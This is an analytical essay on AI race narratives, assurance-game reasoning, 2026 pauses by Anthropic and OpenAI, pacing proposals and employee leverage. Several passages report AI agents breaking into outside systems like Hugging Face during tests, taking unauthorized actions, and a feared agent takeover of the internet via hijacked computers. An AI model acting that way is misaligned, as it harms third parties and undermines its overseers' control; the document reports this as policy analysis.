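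"Determinism" is a strong word for claims that something will happen unless people act differently. A doctor who says that an infection will spread unless the patient takes antibiotics is urging the patient to act. All three texts describe actions that would change the outcome, so none of them is totalising. The finding of determinism is weakest for DAIR, since almost any critic of an injustice believes that it will continue if nobody opposes it.

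There is better evidence that each text describes very few ways out and very few people who could take them. MIRI relies on governments acting together, Andreessen on entrepreneurs whom governments leave alone, and DAIR on communities and grassroots movements. An engineer at an AI company who accepted MIRI's account might conclude that only a treaty matters and overlook what employees could do in the meantime. Alexander's gardener has the same drawback because it makes every smaller effort look pointless.

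Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to try policies on a small scale, watch the results and revise them. They acknowledge the objection that some AI catastrophes might leave no second chance, and answer that policymakers can treat worst cases as hypotheses to test. Such hypotheses may be difficult to test if the disaster would give no warning.

Their study compares three texts, which they call a snapshot, so it cannot show how widely each camp shares these views. They see similar assumptions in government policy, including an American order that presents AI as a contest for global leadership. But they leave open how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved to find out.

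## How believing in a race can help cause one

If officials and executives hear that AI development is a race, they may expect their rivals to hurry, and so hurry too. Their rivals may then notice and do the same, which would make the description correct even if it was wrong at first.

### Prophecies that come true

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so they rush to withdraw their money before the others do, and the bank fails. Merton called a belief a self-fulfilling prophecy only if it was false to begin with, so the rumour would not have counted if the bank had already been insolvent.

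Economic models can also change what they describe. Michel Callon, another sociologist, argued in *The Laws of the Markets* (1998) that economics shapes markets as well as describing them. Donald MacKenzie's main example, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), was the market in options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton) published a way to calculate what an option should cost. Prices on the new Chicago options exchange at first differed widely from the formula. Traders then began carrying sheets of calculated prices, buying options that sold for less and selling ones that sold for more. Within a few years, market prices closely matched the formula, though the match worsened after the crash of October 1987.

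A race model is less likely to come true in this way, because no company earns anything by applying the Armstrong model, whereas a trader could profit from the options formula the same day. If the idea of a race helps to cause one, it probably works more like the rumour about the bank, by changing what people expect of each other.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. The United States began work on it largely from fear that Germany would get one first, but by 1942 German officials had concluded that they could not build a bomb in time for the war. That year the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that research on nuclear fission had vanished from American journals. He guessed that the Americans were building a weapon and urged Stalin to build one too. Soviet spies were sending similar reports. The American project had thus helped to draw the Soviet Union into the race. In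 late 1944 the Allies learned how little Germany had done, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed and the work continued.

### When beliefs decide the outcome

Suppose two developers each choose between pausing and racing, with these payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

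This is an assurance game, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let q be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing is then worth 4q to A, while racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Pausing is better only if q is greater than two-thirds.

If each developer is 75 percent confident that the other will pause, pausing is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so both pause. Now suppose A's managers read several persuasive articles about B's determination to win, and their confidence falls to 60 percent. Pausing is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. B sees this and races too, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had paused. A's managers can then cite B's behaviour as proof that the articles were right. Believing that B had read similar articles about A would have been enough to lower their confidence, even if they thought B didn't want a race.

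If the reward for racing alone is 5, however, racing is worth 2 + 3q, which is greater than 4q for any probability q. A would race even if it were certain that B would pause, so the articles make no difference. People who call the race a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore assume that the developers would pause if they trusted each other enough.

Talk of a race can also change what people think they would gain by winning it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", on which the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all the others. An official who comes to believe this might raise the value of racing alone from 3 to 5. This official would still want to race if shown that China was willing to pause, but might not if shown that the prize was smaller. An official who is wrong about the prize can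 therefore help to cause a race without being wrong about China's intentions.

Developers cannot easily restore trust by making promises. The economist Robert Aumann explained why in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), using a game with the same order of payoffs. Even a developer that intends to race has a reason to promise a pause, because it gets 3 if its rival pauses and only 2 if its rival races. So when several executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, they gave their rivals less reason for confidence than if their companies had let inspectors check how they were using their computers.

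### Inevitability in the Senate and in executives' essays

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach identifies three recurring themes in 15 hours of testimony from six Senate subcommittee hearings. These were that AI has enormous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must stay ahead to protect American values. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Dally also spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead".

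Leach argues that such beliefs make lawmakers' work easier, because lawmakers don't have to solve problems they think nobody can prevent. Leach also says industry witnesses contradict themselves when they call AI unstoppable but warn that regulation could hold it back. But a witness could consistently believe both that AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does and that strict American rules would give other countries the lead.

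The study gives examples of each theme but does not count how many speakers accepted or rejected it. Its figures for who spoke are also inconsistent. The text describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, while the appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes only eight of them purely as technology industry. Belief in inevitability also does not seem to have stopped senators from proposing rules. Less than two months after Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that a pause would not happen, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of powerful models to have a licence. Congress did not enact the proposal.

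Believing that AI is inevitable is different from believing that a particular rival will race. In the game above, a belief in inevitability would lower the payoff of 4 that each side gets if both pause, because each would expect a pause only to delay AI. If that payoff fell below 3, each side would race even if it fully trusted the other to pause.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for this kind of inevitability in two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman places AI at the end of a series that runs from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up years of research, investment and argument as "deep learning worked". Amodei presents humanity as already moving towards democratic values, and AI as a way to reach them faster. Barkett argues that both essays make the decisions of particular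 companies look like the natural course of history.

The two executives are competitors and write very differently, so Barkett concludes that their position at the frontier explains much of what their essays share. This resembles the earlier substitution test, but it covers only two people and includes no essays by anyone outside that position. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded sentence by sentence 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Claims of inevitable progress were common, but the executives differed widely in how much they trusted technology to solve social problems, and their views polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. They evidently had some freedom in what to say, even in that position. Neither Barkett nor Pérez-Urbina claims to know whether the texts persuaded readers.

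### The story of a race with China

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, separated the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) used this distinction to argue that the narrative alone makes safety precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

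Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues followed this with *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper on technology companies as power brokers. One of the four presented much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. According to The New Yorker, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it to justify every policy the company proposed, including looser copyright rules.

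China's published plans look rather different. Its AI+ Initiative, the most detailed account of its national strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Published plans are weak evidence, since a government racing in secret would leave the race out of them. Transformer also notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, and such an effort would be harder to hide. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, so Chinese companies may be more eager for a race than their government.

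If China's government was not racing, the story was false, as Merton's definition requires. It would become self-fulfilling if American conduct then drew China into a race, as Rendall and colleagues fear. There is a little evidence that American statements affect the debate in China, though it is a single remark that Transformer reports second-hand. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

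American officials have also drawn opposite conclusions from the belief that America is racing China. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to stop China from reaching AGI first. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world, including China, ran on American chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with him. If belief in the race can justify both restricting and selling chips, it cannot by itself explain why a government chose one over the other.

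### From words to decisions

It is much easier to show that people talk about a race than to show that this talk changed a decision. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) tries to connect the talk to decisions, using the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. People who hold this belief assume that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that rules slow developers considerably, and that extra speed protects a country better than the rules would. Abiri disputes all three, noting for example that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine could reply that even a small lead will grow once AI systems do most AI research.

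Abiri's paper is a legal and strategic argument against deregulation, and its title refers to the result of deregulation, in which every country's hurry leaves all of them less safe. The paper does not measure how often the race argument persuades anyone. One of its examples is a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 after supporters warned of losing to China. But the ban was one clause in a much larger budget bill, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

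SB 1047, a California bill, would have required safety testing of powerful AI models. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used.

In May 2026, Trump gave the race as his reason for postponing an order on voluntary government review of new models, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) also relayed a report that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed for the delay, so this may not have been his only reason. By 2 June he had signed an order. Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*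 (2026) reports that it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models. The draft had reportedly allowed between 14 and 90 days. The race argument may have briefly delayed the order and perhaps shortened the review, but it did not stop the government from asking for one.

Most of this research therefore documents rhetoric. The few cases that involve decisions also involve lobbying, money or party politics, and nobody has separated the effect of race talk from the effects of these other influences. Researchers could get better evidence by tracing one decision through records of what officials believed about China before and after they heard the race argument. Without such records, it is reasonable to think that talk of a race makes deregulation easier to defend, but much less certain that it has caused many decisions.

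### Rivalry without the story

Actions as well as speeches suggest that the United States and China are rivals. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models. These developers have trained their systems partly on the outputs of American ones, but Brookings notes that this does not fully explain their progress, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in their published work. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so American companies did not invent its ambition.

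These actions are good evidence of rivalry, but weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. A country that expected the winner to take everything would probably not let its chipmakers sell advanced chips to its main opponent, as the United States has done with Nvidia's H200, or let its best developers publish their models for anyone to download, as many Chinese companies do. Free models make more sense as a way to win users. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks the real race is among American companies, as the title of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* indicates. Those companies would know they had competitors even if nobody talked about a race, because they can see each other's products and lose customers to each other. But each may be wrong about whether the others would slow down if it did.

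What people say about a race also affects spending. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project whose backers justified it by the need to stay competitive. After Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the free world had to reach superintelligence first, he started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in chips, energy and data centres. Some of the investors might have bought the same shares without any talk of China, so the size of these sums doesn't show how much the idea of a race contributed.

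Once a government acts on a belief in a race, its rivals have reasons to respond even if they don't share that belief. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation make each other more severe. A Chinese official who never believed in a race to superintelligence would still want to replace the chips China can no longer buy. Better information about American intentions would not remove that motive, though a change in the export rules might.

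## What AI companies have been able to do differently

AI companies have said that slowing down alone would be pointless or would help less careful rivals, but they have rarely said that they were unable to slow down. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their training for weeks at a time, so we can now compare their statements with their actions.

### What the companies said beforehand

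In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense back then", because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much. Using them to study the dangers of AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

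This argument about effectiveness has some force. A pause in 2023 would have delayed every later model too, so researchers would have had no more time between the first models worth studying and the first very dangerous ones. But legislators and companies trying to protect their models from theft might have used six more months well. OpenAI was also willing to discuss slower progress at the time. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year.

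Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model became able to do certain dangerous things, such as helping people make biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic gave up that unconditional approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

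The two lists differ most for AI that could replace or greatly speed up top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such systems be able to show that even attackers backed by leading states could not do much more harm by misusing or stealing them. That would probably require the second-highest of RAND's five security levels. For itself, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep thorough records of its AI development, and have outsiders review its risk reports.

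In an appendix, Anthropic makes promises that depend on its competitors. It aims to stay in line with the industry-wide list if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. If it has a significant lead, it will delay development as needed until it can show that the risk is contained or until the lead is gone. By the earlier calculation, a pause by one company can hold back the frontier for about as long as that company's lead lasts.

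Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also cited tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and an American political climate hostile to regulation. Neither made safeguards harder for Anthropic to adopt. Its other reason was that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to adopt alone. RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible" and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. But Anthropic had introduced its existing safeguards alone, at what it called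 reasonable cost. It therefore had evidence that it might be unable to keep its most demanding promises in future, but not that the earlier ones had been too costly to keep.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

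On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). According to the newsletter Tokenfeed, the company said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers agreed to do the same in a way that everyone could check. Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less, according to a summary from Fudan University. OpenAI preferred to leave such decisions to elected governments, saying that they, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

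Tech Trenches, a technology blog, called Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is too harsh if the companies are in an assurance game, where a sensible company would make this offer and mean it. But if every company makes the offer and none goes first, they can all keep racing without breaking their word.

### Pauses after the summer's attacks

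In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

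Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams during the pause. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, took on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

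In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also dropped plans that month to launch Astra's successor after the model did worse in safety tests (cited in Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026).

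Both companies were therefore able to pause briefly. OpenAI made the same point in September, saying that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Whether the pauses depended on the particular people in charge is less clear. Both companies had just seen their own systems attack outsiders, and most executives facing the same embarrassment and legal danger might also have stopped for a few weeks. A pause that didn't follow a recent accident would be better evidence that a company's leaders had made an unusual choice.

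### From the September essay to the November delay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

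Amodei's three steps were to admit outside evaluators to each frontier company, to set shared standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and to make agreements with authoritarian governments as far as each side could check compliance. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for anyone else. Amodei considered them the key to verifying any later promise about pace. In the earlier assurance game, each developer paused only if it was at least two-thirds confident that its rival would pause. Promises could not provide that confidence, but reports from evaluators inside the rival company might.

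Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, and Musk repeated a suggestion that competitors review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body that might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less keen. Freedom Bunker reports that he told the laboratories to police themselves, which he said required neither anyone's permission nor a cartel.

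Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's Dianne Penn told CNBC. Amodei's essay had also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The executives' agreement in principle thus required little of them at first.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if progress on safety was too slow. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the system. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security projects and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic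 was also withholding new frontier models from general release until it could detect misuse more reliably.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of choice than the summer's pauses, although the summer's attacks were recent enough to have influenced it.

### The 14-day rule

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. He compared such waiting periods to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

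The rule slows development by much less than 14 days. Suppose a new model makes research 20 percent faster. During the wait, researchers continue at the old speed and fall behind by 2.8 days' work, which they make up in a little over two days with the new model. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay development by 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore delays development most when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when Amodei is most worried. It also gives people two weeks to examine a model before it helps develop the next one, which may be more valuable than the delay.

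### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a common ceiling for how capable their models may become, and not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring them. One possible milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning.

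Pachocki wanted to base the ceiling partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, while a perfect predictor would score 1. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as logarithms, which come from tests on the company's own code. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) adds one that Mustafa Suleyman published for a Microsoft model tested on the same data. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, they correspond to the following numbers of equally likely continuations:

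| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equally likely continuations |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| **Microsoft's MAI-2 Base** | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| **OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems** | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| **Level at which OpenAI expects further major abilities** | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

If the companies had agreed to stop at 0.76, OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while Microsoft could have continued until it caught up. A common ceiling therefore removes the leaders' advantage but, unlike a lone pause, prevents anyone from overtaking them. When the companies lifted the ceiling, however, they would restart from almost the same position, and close races are the most dangerous in the Armstrong model.

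Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks perplexity is hard to manipulate, whereas companies can prepare a model specifically for an ordinary test. But he acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different data, and that teaching a model to reason step by step can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company at the ceiling could therefore keep making its models more powerful by other means. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

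On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. They gave no figure or timetable either. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited what it lost by pausing in September as a reason for common standards. The company had shown that it could withstand one pause, but now said it should not have to keep losing ground whenever it was careful.

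### The race to the top

Amodei's theory of the "race to the top" is that one company's conduct can change another's without any agreement between them. In his main example, Anthropic's recruits tell the companies they turned down why they did so, which gives those companies a reason to copy Anthropic's practices. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He stresses that "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

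The Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case of Anthropic setting an example for other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication. Governments were also asking for such plans before the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, so the policy was probably not the only cause. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is clearer evidence of Anthropic's influence, because Altman was answering Amodei directly. Suleyman's publication of Microsoft's perplexity figure suggests that OpenAI can set an example too. Customers may also reward a company for refusing demands. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company rejected demands from the Pentagon, according to an Axios report cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*.

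Most of these practices are cheap and easy to see. Suppose a practice costs $10 million a year, and a company without it loses five recruits worth $3 million each. Copying the practice would keep $15 million worth of recruits and leave the company $5 million better off. If the practice were a delay that cost $500 million in sales, keeping those recruits would offset only a small part of the loss. The race to the top is therefore a plausible way to spread published frameworks and outside evaluation, but a less promising way to spread long delays. Companies can also copy a competitor that backs away from its commitments, as GovAI feared they would after Anthropic revised its policy.

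Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He concedes that a company can set an example from second place, but Anthropic's share prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. If Anthropic needs that schedule to remain influential, a slower schedule would be the hardest practice for it to demonstrate to its rivals.

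### What the delays cost

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an AP report carried by WPXI. The rise does not prove that the company could afford the delay, because MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close and funds that track those indexes had to buy them. Investors also already knew about most of the delay from Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, which disclosed that the company was postponing the pretraining of a new model for more than a month.

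Investors could have read about the delay of more than a month, but they still paid $83 a share on 19 November and gave the company $81.3 billion, in the largest stock market debut on record. They evidently did not think the delay threatened the company's survival. The prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. But companies list many possible dangers in such documents, partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence of how large the loss would be.

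Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which Amodei later wrote had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet within months the company was profitable enough to go public. Karpf wrote in September that it was close to two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI. He thought Amodei's concern was probably genuine, but not strong enough to delay the listing.

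The full cost of the November decision will come later, because pretraining is an early stage and a delay mainly affects sales in the months when the new model would otherwise have been available. Anthropic's autumn products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, came out before the delay could affect them. Still, a company that had just raised $81.3 billion could probably have survived a delay much longer than six weeks. A smaller laboratory, with less cash and perhaps less patient investors, might not have.

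### Whether anyone else slowed down

Rivals did not visibly slow their releases during the autumn. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and new flagship models from Chinese laboratories in nearly every month of the year. But these releases are weak evidence about the effect of Anthropic's delay, because the companies must have trained most of the models before they could have known about it. The start dates of rivals' next large training runs would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

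METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and worked at the new speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before over the year, or 1.15 times at the bottom of METR's range. The delay is therefore too short to offset the recent acceleration. METR did its work before most of the delay, so its estimate cannot show whether Anthropic has since slowed down. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear instructions, and Tech Trenches complains that some of Anthropic's products got worse in everyday use over the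 same period.

The delay could be more effective at protecting Anthropic's own models. Amodei reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work. If these measures make theft harder, a rival is less likely to acquire a frontier model without building it. Withholding a model from the public is not always enough to protect it, since an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the same day in April that Anthropic announced it was too dangerous for general release.

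### Who can check a delay

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside will see pretraining begin. One critic on social media suggested that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. The prospectus is some evidence against that, because it described the postponement as a measure against theft, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But a company can have several reasons for a delay and disclose only the most flattering one.

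The delay was also incomplete, since Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's answer that this research will recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

Embedded evaluators could settle some of these questions. Amodei wrote in September, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic has begun working with them, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zvi thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, in order to protect their trade secrets. Karpf makes the more basic objection that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal authority. Evaluators who depend on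 a company for access, and perhaps for their next job, may hesitate to embarrass it.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and says that only a law can make every company comply. He thinks companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time.

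For now, Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. In the summer, its reassigned teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old work. If the company published similar criteria for the January training run and let evaluators report whether it had met them, outsiders could tell whether the delay lasted until the safety work was finished or until the company was ready to train.

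## What employees can change

Anthropic's staff will know whether the January training run has started, and whether the safety teams were ready for it, without waiting for an outside evaluator, because they see the schedules and test results. The company also cannot train a model without at least some of its staff. This gives them power over the company that outsiders lack, though how much depends on how many of them act together.

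### Where the power comes from and what limits it

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and Fortune (2024) reported that experienced researchers were already getting pay packages as high as $10 million. These researchers also know things that the public doesn't, so a warning from them carries more weight than the same warning from an outside critic. Companies that want to hire them need a good reputation among researchers, which is why Amodei's recruits could interest other companies in a practice just by explaining why they had turned those companies down.

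Their pay also ties them to the company. Much of it comes as shares that vest, or become theirs, only after they have stayed for a certain time. Someone who resigns early loses the unvested shares. A foreign researcher on a common type of American work visa also has about 60 days to find another employer. Confidentiality terms limit what people may say after leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Under its documents, those who refused could lose shares they already owned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

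Resigning may also help a competitor. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had come second to products, and then took a similar job at Anthropic. The move may have done some good if Anthropic was the more careful company, but he was still working for a company in the race.

### One resignation and fifty

Suppose 100 researchers train a company's models, and the company can find and train one replacement a week. If one researcher resigns, one post is empty for a week. If 50 resign together, the company fills the first post after a week and the last after 50 weeks. In total, it loses 1,275 weeks of one person's work (1 + 2 + ... + 50), or almost 13 weeks of the whole team's.

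| Researchers who resign together | Time until the last post is filled | Loss, in weeks of the whole team's work |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 week | 0.01 |
| **10** | 10 weeks | 0.55 |
| **50** | 50 weeks | 12.75 |

Fifty resignations create 1,275 times as much work for the company as one. A researcher who says "they would only replace me" is nearly right about resigning alone, but 50 researchers who reason this way underestimate what they could do together. The real difference is probably larger, because the company would hire the best replacements first and the remaining staff would have to train them all.

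A setback for the company does not necessarily delay the frontier. If the company's lead is only six weeks, a rival will reach the same capabilities first, and may reach them even sooner if the 50 researchers join it.

A joint threat to resign can also work without anyone leaving, whereas someone who has already resigned can no longer make that threat. But both the company and the employees making the threat have to believe it. A researcher who would walk out with 49 colleagues might sensibly refuse to walk out with two. Employees are then in an assurance game of their own, in which each needs to know how many others are willing before committing.

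### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in the spring of 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

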